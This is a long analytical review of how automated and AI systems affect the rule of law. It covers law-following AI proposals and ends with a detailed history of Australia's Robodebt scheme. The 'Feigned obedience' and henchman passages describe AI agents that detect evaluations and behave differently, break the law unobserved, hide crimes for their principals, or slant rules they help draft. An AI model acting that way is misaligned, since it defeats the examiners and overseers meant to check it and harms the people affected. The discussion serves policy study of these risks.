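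Both learned models and much simpler tools put equality before the law at risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare agency used a model to flag families for investigation, and researchers with access to its data found that the model alone produced larger racial disparities than the agency's workers did. The model also counted a parent's use of publicly funded mental health care, but private clinics did not have to share their records, so wealthier parents could escape notice. Some 158 Dutch municipalities searched for welfare fraud with what was essentially an elaborate spreadsheet, not a learned model. Its warning signs included driving a taxi, working as a hairdresser and living in a low-income area, and researchers found no statistical evidence for any of them.

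An authority can also create inequality by choosing where to use a system. After the government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' predicted grades, lowering almost 40 per cent of them. But where five or fewer pupils at a school took a subject, Ofqual relied mainly on the teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. State schools usually have larger classes, so they did worse. After a public outcry, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

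Judicial review is less effective when judges and claimants lack information. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the High Court saw "an air of unreality" in the claim that the police had neglected the risk of bias. Mr Bridges had no proof that the software was biased, but his expert could not look for any without access to the manufacturer's training data. The Court of Appeal took the claim seriously and reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts. Poland has gone further and made secrecy a legal duty. Its tax authority uses a system called STIR to flag suspicious bank transactions, and can freeze a company's accounts based on the results. Anyone who discloses the algorithm without permission can go to prison for up to five years. This secrecy keeps the algorithm from fraudsters, but also from companies whose accounts have been frozen.

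A successful claim may also leave the underlying system unchanged. A court can annul one decision without examining the code that produced it, so the same fault can keep affecting people who have not sued.

Smuha's last principle is the separation of powers. When an agency turns a statute into code, the executive decides what the legislature's words mean, applies its reading to everyone at once and can change that reading without a vote. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for instance, used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. After President Trump ordered more detention, the agency removed the option to recommend release. Smuha concedes that the order already bound the officers, but the change to the tool made it even harder for them to treat an unusual case differently.

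### Algorithmic rule by law

Smuha calls the combined threat "algorithmic rule by law". An authority keeps up the appearance of applying the law, but a handful of people can reshape how it applies by altering a central system that few outsiders understand. She identifies five features:

- Officials treat the application of law as a technical exercise and put efficiency ahead of justice.
- The people who design the systems gain power over decisions that trained officials used to make.
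- Software applies one narrow reading of the law, and nobody can soften it in a hard case.
- Courts, legislatures and the public struggle to see the design choices, and so to hold anyone accountable for them.
- A later government can turn the same infrastructure to worse purposes.

The last of these is partly a prediction, but Belgium offers a mild example. After the terrorist attacks of 2016, the authorities installed cameras that read number plates to catch terrorists and other criminals. They have since begun using the cameras to catch drivers who owe income tax or alimony.

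Smuha avoids the phrase "rule by algorithms" because people still hold the power. Her theory is therefore compatible with the view that existing law binds automated government. She accepts that public authorities remain legally responsible but argues that this responsibility is losing its practical effect. She wants a system's design to be checked before an authority uses it, and suggests that courts should be able to review the decision to introduce it.

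She acknowledges that her evidence is limited because she deliberately chose systems that endanger the rule of law, from among those about which information was available. Such a sample can show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. It leaves out successes such as the Swedish student finance board, and may leave out failures that authorities have kept secret.

It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from automation. Indiana's call for bids listed moving people off welfare as one aim, and a harsh paper process might have served that aim too. The Dutch childcare-allowance affair began with a harsh reading of the statute, which the software then helped to apply widely. Smuha claims only that automation can make such problems worse. To find out how much worse, researchers would need to compare error rates and successful appeals in the same programme before and after an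 agency automated it. The Allegheny comparison between the model and the workers comes closest, but it covers only one agency.

### Rules made for one person

Most legal rules are crude. A speed limit, for example, treats careful and reckless drivers alike. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat have argued for using data to fit the law to each person, so that a computer might set a driver's limit from her record, her car and the weather. Timothy Endicott and Karen Yeung, quoted by Smuha, see the appeal of escaping the law's "clumsy dependence on general rules", but warn that norms personalised by computer would pose serious problems for the rule of law.

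Endicott and Yeung argue that a community can be ruled by law only if it empowers public bodies to make and apply the law by reasoned decision. If a computer set one driver's speed limit at 43 miles an hour, there might be nobody who had decided on that figure and could defend it. Smuha sees the same loss of reasoned decision-making when officials approve a system's recommendations without scrutiny, or when an authority leaves the system's design to a contractor.

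Smuha adds that giving each person an individual score may hide unequal treatment, because no two cases look alike. A driver who thinks her limit is unfair needs to know what limits other people got and why. She can compare her case with theirs if officials work from published guidelines.

But law already adjusts to individuals. Judges fit sentences to offenders, and benefit payments often depend on income and the number of children. A benefit formula is still a general rule if the government publishes it and anyone can use it to calculate a payment. Personalised norms threaten the rule of law when people cannot read the formula, or when it changes each time an engineer retrains the model.

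### Power that is lawful but arbitrary

Veitch is the most pessimistic of these writers. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that is neither legal nor illegal. According to Veitch, AI companies reach a-legality in two stages. They begin with what he calls "venture legalism", using the law and its loopholes to build profitable systems quickly. For example, when a company collects text and images from the internet to train a model, it claims to act lawfully while copyright holders call the practice illegal. A court can settle that dispute in the usual way.

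Once trained, a model reasons and acts in ways its makers did not program. Veitch argues that legal categories no longer apply and that addressing law to the model would be futile, because it is not a legal person, has no intention in the legal sense and does not respond to the threat of punishment. His most advanced example is an AI agent that runs on a decentralised computer network and controls its own money and computing power.

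The horse comparison helps him less than he supposes. Horses can't follow statutes, but courts can make their owners pay for the damage they do. There is a gap in liability only if no person owns, runs or profits from the AI system, or if no court can reach the person who does. An agent on a decentralised network may come close to this, but the example describes a technical capability, not a case in which an injured person went to court and found nobody to sue.

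Veitch is more convincing when he draws on the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek wrote in 1944 that a power can be arbitrary even when the law fully authorises it, because a statute can let an official do whatever he likes. Veitch's example is English law, which until the 1990s let a husband rape his wife without legal consequences. The husband's power was lawful, arbitrary and beyond review, in a country that most people would have said had the rule of law.

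Lawmakers can create unaccountable power over AI in the same way. Veitch notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems for military, defence and national security purposes. He also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that trade secrets law often shields the companies that supply governments with surveillance technology.

Hayek's distinction shows a weakness in the view that existing law is enough. If a statute gives an agency wide power and judges defer to it, the agency can stay within the law without anyone testing its choices.

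Veitch also doubts that better laws could solve the problem. He anticipates the objection that England eventually changed its law on marital rape, and replies that a comparable change for AI would mean giving up property, rights and other foundations of a capitalist legal order. That seems exaggerated. England ended the husband's immunity without giving up any of these, and a legislature could likewise require suppliers to disclose government software to a court. Hayek's point is a good reason to demand stricter statutes, but it doesn't show that statutes are useless.

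The French jurist Alain Supiot argued similarly before the recent advances in AI. In *Governance by Numbers*, first published in French in 2015, he argues that numerical targets are displacing government by law. A general law sets limits and leaves people free to act within them. Someone who works to a target must keep adjusting her conduct to improve a figure someone else has chosen, and law becomes one more tool for improving it. Supiot finds this in Soviet planning as well as in modern management, so it does not depend on AI. Indiana's call centres fit his description well, since their staff could improve the figures by wrongly turning people away.

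Veitch fears that power will come to be directed by no one, while Supiot fears people who govern by choosing what to measure. Automated optimisation as public bodies use it today looks more like Supiot's case, because someone has to choose the objective. A court can at least ask who chose it and what law allowed them to.

### A changing balance between law and code

Ződi and Bódig reply that predictions of law's death rest on too narrow a picture of law. Brownsword and Lucy have in mind fields such as crime, contract and property, where the law sets broad limits and people argue afterwards about whether someone crossed them. Modern states also produce a great deal of what Ződi and Bódig call compliance regulation, which tells people step by step what to do. It might require a particular type of fire alarm, for example, whereas the older kind of law imposes a general duty not to injure others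 by carelessness. Compliance regulation spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s and left courts with less to decide well before software could enforce it, a trend that technological management continues.

They also argue that although the new arrangement no longer guides the golf cart drivers, as the old rule did, legal rules can still guide whoever designs the carts, buys them and chooses the settings. On this account, the law now addresses different people, and it disappears only if no person is responsible for what the technology does to others.

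Lucy anticipated this reply. He grants that designers remain answerable for now, but suggests that their role may shrink as systems come to act on data instead of instructions. Ződi and Bódig call that "a hypothetical at best". Their answer is fair for golf carts but weaker for AI agents, which work out how to reach a goal themselves, although a person still chooses to deploy them.

Ződi and Bódig think technology spreads because of politics and budgets, not by its own force. Voters keep demanding regulation, but governments are reluctant to pay for the staff to carry it out, so they turn to software in the hope of closing the gap. If they are right, politics can also slow the change, and Ződi and Bódig expect law and code to coexist in changing proportions.

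Ződi and Bódig use online platforms as their test case because control there is normally exercised through code. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and run a complaints system, which brings legal procedure into a space that companies govern by software. But the Act largely leaves platforms to decide how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules. Its companion, the Digital Markets Act, applied in practice to 22 services of six companies when Ződi and Bódig wrote. They worry that repeatedly renegotiating rules with so few powerful firms may compromise regulators' authority, and they see no guarantee that public authorities will keep a reasonable balance.

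Their reply works better against Lucy than against Smuha. They set aside systems that predict, and they leave the rule of law for others to discuss because they are asking whether state law can absorb technological management and remain recognisably law. It probably can. But law could survive in this form and still have a weaker hold on the people who use its power. A state might have plenty of law addressed to engineers and contractors, for example, while a claimant whose benefit has stopped finds nobody who can hear her case.

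## The view that AI systems must themselves be built to obey the law

A caseworker can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI agent that replaces the caseworker may not refuse unless it is built to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should require this. They propose that legislatures place legal duties on AI agents, and that anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes role be required to use one designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They consider government the clearest case and are unsure when the requirement should extend to private uses.

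The agents they have in mind could do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. No such agent existed when they wrote, and they think a statute would need a less demanding definition of an agent.

In August 2025, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. Three of the proposal's four authors helped organise the meeting, so its generally optimistic tone is unsurprising, but Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also contains much criticism.

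### Loyal, but only within the law

An agent is loyal if it consistently does what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants. O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of loyal agent. One, an "AI henchman", breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. It may still obey a law when that serves its principal better, just as a drug smuggler has good reason to obey the speed limit. It treats the law as a penalty term, a possible loss to weigh against its principal's gains, as does the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes.

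A law-following agent behaves more like someone who accepts a rule as a standard for her own conduct, an attitude that H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. The proposal only requires developers to make the agent act as if it had this attitude, whether or not software really can.

AI henchmen could be more useful to a criminal than human accomplices. They would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, their memories might be erasable, and they could hide a crime even from their principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to buy them if they are available, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to its user.

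The law already expects human agents to put the law before their employer's wishes, since an employee has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction. It also imposes some requirements of lawfulness on companies. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duty of good faith, and courts can dissolve companies that persistently break the law. These rules work largely by controlling the people who act for a company. An AI agent may act without any such person, so the proposal is to design the agent itself to obey the law.

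### Duties without personhood

Legal persons have both rights and duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower status, the "legal actor", for any entity to which the law attributes actions and assigns duties, whether or not it has rights. The law already gives rights to young children, people in comas and some rivers while expecting little or nothing of them, because they cannot reason about what they owe to others. An AI agent can reason about a legal duty and adjust its behaviour, which O'Keefe and colleagues argue is enough for it to bear one. Similarly, if a knife could detect that its holder was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so. The main historical example of people with duties and no rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only to reject as a model.

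Nobody can imprison a program, but placing a legal duty on it is useful for establishing who else is responsible. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, so a court that wanted to treat an AI agent's owner like an employer would first have to find that the agent had acted wrongfully. Without such duties, people could also escape legal obligations by replacing human agents with artificial ones.

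Some workshop participants thought that discussing an agent's duties would distract attention from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Other participants thought the proposal gave agents too few protections, because a court might be unable to judge fairly whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had something like a lawyer, a right of appeal and legal defences. Lawfare's proceedings accept this but maintain that agents would need far fewer rights than people. Developers would often have their own reasons to supply the defence, since a finding against an agent could make its developer liable.

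Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent. O’Keefe and colleagues leave open how courts should find one in software, but they think several methods could work:

- A court could presume that an agent knows any information that someone has entered into it.
- It could read the written reasoning that many models produce on the way to an answer, although this text may not accurately reflect how the model reached it.
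- The legislature could drop the mental element for AI agents. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property does not commit fraud, whatever is or is not in its mind.

The third method seems the most useful for design, because engineers can test what an agent does more easily than what it intends. Participants at the workshop were evenly split on whether a person's mental state is what she actually experiences or whatever best explains her behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the second view.

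### Why law and not ethics

Safety researchers use the term intent alignment for making a system reliably do what its user intends. It offers no protection when the user intends harm, so some researchers would also give agents moral principles that users cannot override. Lawfare's proceedings give reasons why legal limits might be better. Elected legislatures have a stronger claim to constrain everybody's agents than whoever picks the moral principles. Constitutions, statutes and judgments are also identifiable texts, usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

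In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) treats law-following AI as part of a wider field called legal alignment. Kolt, Caputo and others (2026) define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. This includes respecting the values behind legal institutions as well as complying with particular rules.

The wider aim matters because an agent could exploit loopholes without breaking any rule as written. The security researcher Bruce Schneier has imagined an AI system with all the world's financial data and laws, and the goal of making as much profit as legally possible. He expects it to find new loopholes, some too complex for people ever to notice. Kolt suggests that an agent with Hart's internal point of view might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, but calls building one "a tall order".

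### Reading the law instead of coding it

Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly assumed that programmers would translate a few chosen rules into code before anyone used the system. This might work for a car that has to obey speed limits, but nobody could list in advance every law that a general-purpose agent might break. The assumption made sense when software could not interpret ordinary legal language, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models have made it outdated. An agent can look up a statute and the latest cases, reason about how they apply, and consult a human lawyer when the answer is unclear. It could also ask a second AI system that specialises in law.

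Their evidence was promising but mixed. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Poor recall matters less if an agent can search for the text. Models have also improved since. According to Lawfare's proceedings, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned nothing higher than a B in 2022. These results show that models increasingly know the law, which does not guarantee that they will obey it.

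Developers have begun to write legal limits into the documents that guide their models. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws. Kolt points out that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not list legal compliance among its absolute limits, and suggests that regulators could require such documents to direct agents more explicitly to obey the law.

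Hildebrandt's objection that code fixes one interpretation in advance applies less to agents that read statutes directly. Such an agent can apply the words "suitable work" to each claimant's circumstances, and can take account of a new judgment without waiting for a programmer. But many agencies may run agents built on the same few models. Kolt warns that agents which write and interpret law could then create a "legal monoculture", sharing the same biases and making the same mistakes. One model's habitual reading of "suitable" might decide thousands of cases almost as firmly as a line of code, and would be harder to find because nobody had written it down.

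### Which laws, and whose interpretation

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to put the central parts of criminal and constitutional law first, together with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), rather than obey every law perfectly. They leave the exact list to later research. They are also open to letting an agent run some risk of acting illegally, so their proposal isn't quite a hard constraint.

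Some such allowance is hard to avoid, because lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. The agent could predict what a court would decide, but somebody would then have to choose how much risk is acceptable. An agent that refused whenever it saw a 5 per cent chance of illegality would turn down much lawful work. One that refused only above 50 per cent would sometimes go ahead when it was almost as likely as not to be breaking the law.

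A prediction doesn't give a legal reason either. At the workshop, the computer scientist Katie Atkinson described systems that map the arguments for and against a legal conclusion and can therefore justify it step by step. Researchers have built such systems for American trade secrets law and for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Building them requires some of the hand-coding that the proposal was meant to avoid, though researchers are trying to combine the maps with language models.

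Designers also have to decide whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, a question that divides judges. The participants raised this problem but did not solve it. They were more hopeful about open-ended standards such as reasonableness, because models often apply them as people do. The law professor Yonathan Arbel found that language models, like human jurors, decide whether someone was careless mainly by how common a precaution is. They give less weight to its cost and effectiveness, which most scholars think should matter more. Lawfare's proceedings present the resemblance as remarkable, but it also means a model could predict jurors' verdicts well while applying what most scholars consider the wrong test.

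Who controls the interpretation of the law matters a great deal when public bodies use AI agents. If a ministry could tell its agents which reading of a statute to adopt, they would obey the ministry's version of the law. The agents would bind the ministry only if they put the decisions of independent courts ahead of the ministry's reading.

### Why liability may not be enough

An owner who had to pay for all the harm their AI agent did would have a strong reason to choose a lawful agent. O'Keefe and colleagues support such liability and want to add design requirements, mainly because they expect liability to work badly in government.

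Their main example is an American prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The state is immune from his claim, but federal law lets him sue the warden personally for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages.

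If an AI agent ran the prison and sent the same false note, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The state would remain immune, and there would be no warden whose liability it could cover. The medical staff would have acted on a false instruction, so the prisoner would have no claim against them either. He would get nothing, solely because the prison had replaced its warden with software.

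The example depends heavily on American rules of immunity, and a legislature could close this gap in liability by making the state liable for its agents, much as the British Parliament intervened after *Khan Properties*. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight. A human warden also has reason to fear prison and personal lawsuits, and an AI agent would have no such fear unless its designers built in a substitute.

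The case is less clear for private companies. Some workshop participants thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers and corporations answer for their staff. Others pointed to insurance. If insurers pay the claims, liability makes companies more careful only when insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and they seem to have had little success doing so for cybersecurity. It could also be unjust to hold a user fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction. Few participants disputed that liability would be less effective at deterring unlawful conduct by a government's AI agents than by its human ones.

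### Permission before use

O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an AI agent for the most dangerous uses, especially in government, to show first that it follows the law. They compare this with the rules that generally keep people with serious criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces, which apply before those people have a chance to abuse the power of the job. The requirement would matter most for agents able to carry out a ruler's unlawful orders.

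Fines and damages would deter people from building, possessing or using henchmen in other settings. The proposal also mentions nullification rules, which treat certain acts as legally void, and technical barriers that would prevent henchmen from running at large computing facilities.

Any scheme for licensing government AI agents needs an examiner independent of the government that wants to use them. Otherwise, a ministry could approve agents that would break the law on its orders. In the private sector, licensing also tends to favour large, established firms, and some critics fear it would concentrate power in their hands.

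### Feigned obedience

A licence is useful only if the agent behaves the same way after the examination as during it. Katalina Hernandez Delgado examines the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) and objects that a model may only pretend to obey. Kolt gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. Present-day agents often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, and a far more capable agent might break the law only in ways that people could not readily detect.

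If developers reward a model for conduct that examiners approve of, the model may learn to satisfy examiners rather than to obey the law. It could then break the law when nobody is checking, without anything like malice.

The workshop gave no direct answer. According to Lawfare's proceedings, evaluators should ask whether a test resembles real use, whether its questions have leaked into training data and whether a system can game it. They should also examine how well the system withstands inputs designed to mislead it and how openly its developers explain how it works. These checks would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but they may fail to catch one that can tell when it is being tested. Kolt suggests using advanced AI systems to evaluate other agents. Developers have done this for several years, though Kolt does not claim the method is risk-free.

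Peter Salib, a law professor, proposed a fallback at the workshop in case developers cannot make agents obedient in time. He would give AI agents property and contract rights, so that even an agent with goals at odds with ours would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. Agents would then act out of self-interest rather than obedience, somewhat like Holmes's bad man. Kolt fears that this could backfire, because corporations have used their legal status to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest.

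The problem goes beyond testing because, as the proceedings acknowledge, developers do not yet know how to build agents that reliably do what their principals intend, let alone agents that refuse them for the right reasons. An honest examiner might therefore have to reject every agent for some years. The proposal could accommodate that result, since O'Keefe and colleagues also consider banning or severely limiting government use of AI agents and take no strong position against doing so. But the requirement would then work as a ban, and officials eager to save money would press for an easier test.

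### Unjust laws and perfect obedience

Law-following AI can be seen as automated compliance, in which a system keeps within the law without an inspector or a court having to intervene. This could be efficient, because regulators can seldom monitor large numbers of opaque systems. But people are used to laws that authorities enforce only some of the time, and often resent full enforcement even of laws they support. Participants at the workshop discussed what would happen if software checked every website against the EU's data protection rules. Provisions that authorities rarely apply could suddenly have large effects that legislators never intended.

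Kolt is more worried about unjust laws. If AI agents detected and punished every breach, they could make civil disobedience impossible, and people who wanted to challenge a law might be penalised before a court could hear them.

That objection applies mainly to agents that police the public. An agent that refuses to break the law for its owner restrains the owner, which is desirable when the owner is a government. But the objection would also apply if ordinary people came to rely on agents for most of what they do, because they would then be unable to break a rule even in an emergency, like Brownsword's golfers.

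Lawfare's proceedings argue that, for many laws at least, agents should probably not obey perfectly. This is sensible, but somebody must then decide which breaches to tolerate. If developers decide, private companies will be choosing which of a legislature's laws apply in practice. Refusals can also be unfair. A model might learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

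An agent that refuses only illegal orders would carry out a cruel statute as faithfully as a humane one. It could object if the constitution forbade the cruelty, which is a good reason to give constitutional law high priority. If the constitution allowed the cruelty, a human official might still refuse on grounds of conscience, but the agent would not. Law-following AI therefore protects the rule of law in Raz's narrow sense better than in Bingham's.

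Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University, suggested a more flexible approach at the workshop. Trustees and company directors owe duties of loyalty to the people they serve, and an AI agent might owe similar duties to many people at once, perhaps including the general public. Such an agent could consider whether an order was unjust. But it would have more discretion than most officials, and a court would struggle to decide when it had balanced these duties wrongly.

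Obeying the law may also not be enough. Existing law was written to govern people, and Kolt points out that billions of AI agents could each make harmless, lawful decisions that together do serious damage.

### When agents help to write the law

The proposal relies on the law having a source other than the agents it governs. Kolt doubts this will remain true. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with AI, and some American federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions.

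Kolt sees a conflict of interest here. An agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient, for example by drafting cryptocurrency regulations that remove obstacles to its own transactions. Kolt's closest existing example is Claude's constitution, which lists several Claude models among its authors and credits them with some of the first drafts. But this is company guidance, not legislation, and Anthropic invited the models to contribute. It is evidence that developers will let models help write their own rules, but not that the models have slanted them.

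Agents could do harm in this role even if they were unbiased. Kolt imagines them breaching several of Fuller's requirements by rewriting rules faster than people can learn them, giving judgments that people can't follow, and setting standards of care that no human could meet.

The workshop participants concentrated on how agents should follow law that people have made, but their argument about legitimacy suggests a partial reply. Legislators can amend or reject a draft written by an agent, and it becomes law only if they vote for it. This safeguard works as long as they understand what they are voting for and have time to consider alternatives. If they merely approve what an agent proposes, the law loses much of the democratic authority that made it a better guide than a developer's ethics.

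Kolt calls this risk legal disempowerment and wants researchers in legal alignment to make it a central concern. As a modest precaution, a legislature could bar AI agents from helping to draft laws that govern AI agents. But such a ban would be hard to enforce if lawmakers and their staff used the same models for the rest of their work.

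## Whether courts stop unlawful automated schemes, and how soon

If an automated system is not built to refuse unlawful orders, the people it harms depend on tribunals and courts to stop it. The fullest record of how well this works is from Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the federal government used software from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

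### Debts that nobody owed

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, had recipients' reports of those earnings. The tax office had employers' figures, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method lawyers call income averaging. If the result was higher than the recipient had reported, and she did not show that it was wrong, the department assumed she had been hiding income.

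In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work at A$2,000 each. She spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earns nothing and truthfully reports nothing. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but averaging gives a different answer:

- income assigned to every fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
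- supposed overpayment in each fortnight on benefit: (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425
- supposed debt for the year: 13 × 425 = A$5,525

The department could add a penalty of 10 per cent, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50.

If her employer had told the tax office which fortnights she worked, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each of them and found no debt. But employers only had to report earnings by financial year. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same every fortnight, but it gives wrong results for people with casual or seasonal work, who are among the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

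For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch only as a reason to review the file, according to the overview chapter of the royal commission's report (Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and asked employers for details when the recipient could not explain the mismatch. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

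Robodebt's software applied coded rules and did not optimise anything. But the officials who designed the scheme were pursuing an objective, since the budget package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings depended on cutting out the officers who had checked whether a debt existed.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

In late 2014, before averaging began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that it might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015, a memorandum to ministers said the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March.

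After pilots in 2015, the department launched the full online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of everyone the online system had dealt with. By then newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and one report was about a young man's suicide. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point.

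The department paused the scheme for improvements while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into it. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017, he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation. The scheme resumed, and whenever anyone questioned its legality, ministers cited his report.

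An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that the Act did not permit averaging of this kind. The department left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

Two women then went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised the department in March that averaging had no statutory basis. The department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and let the court rule on it. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, which arrived in September and was against averaging too.

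Deanna Amato brought the second case with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Centrelink had sent eight letters to her old address, raised a debt of A$2,754 and taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87 before she knew about any of it. After she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank for her real earnings, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Six days later it conceded Amato's case, and the court made consent orders stating that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Amato also received A$92 in interest.

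Once somebody reached the Federal Court, then, the government gave way within a year. Most of the delay came earlier.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

Recipients could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal much more cheaply than in court, and they often won. Justice Kyrou (2024), who was the tribunal's president, reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017, one member, Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it specific questions of law, but it did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered.

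The department followed such rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Its justification was that not every tribunal member rejected the method. An appeal to the second tier could have settled the disagreement, but second-tier decisions, unlike first-tier ones, were usually published. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department appealed none of the adverse decisions, so later applicants had no way of knowing that others had won on the same point.

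The department also had a financial incentive to concede individual cases quietly. Giving up one person's debt cost it a few thousand dollars, while the scheme was supposed to recover A$1.1 billion for the first three financial years alone. Any authority that can settle with the few people who sue has the same incentive, whether or not it automates its decisions.

In any case, few people sued. Even if all 431 decisions concerned different people, there was only about one decision for every thousand people affected. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so most recipients could not have known what was wrong with the calculation. Some paid money they did not owe because they could not prove that they did not owe it.

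Several officials and bodies might have connected the cases but did not. The law required the secretary of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about them. The Administrative Review Council, an expert body that could have examined the pattern, had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget. Kyrou thinks the council would likely have publicly recommended ending the scheme.

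Sales expects judicial review to fill the gaps in countries without a comprehensive law on automated decisions. Judging by Robodebt, this can take years if the authority decides which cases reach a court.

### Refunds, settlements and responsibility

The refunds began in 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a class action over the money it had taken. The royal commission counted A$746 million in refunds to some 381,000 people. The government also cancelled the unpaid debts.

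In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds, to be shared among about 394,000 people, an average of less than A$300 each. The judge was scathing about the scheme, but according to the court's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and recalled the saying that one should usually prefer a "stuff up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

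The findings of a royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, contradicted that assessment. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Lawyers for the victims used the new evidence to reopen the settlement and added a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly abuses a public power. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, InDaily reported in *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

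Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and set aside the key orders of 2021. He said the scheme's creators had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". His ruling also lets people claim for psychiatric illness they suffered after a relative's death connected with a Robodebt. But the case settled, so the misfeasance claim never went to trial.

The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement. After the litigation funder takes its A$35 million, the average payment is roughly A$3,500. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

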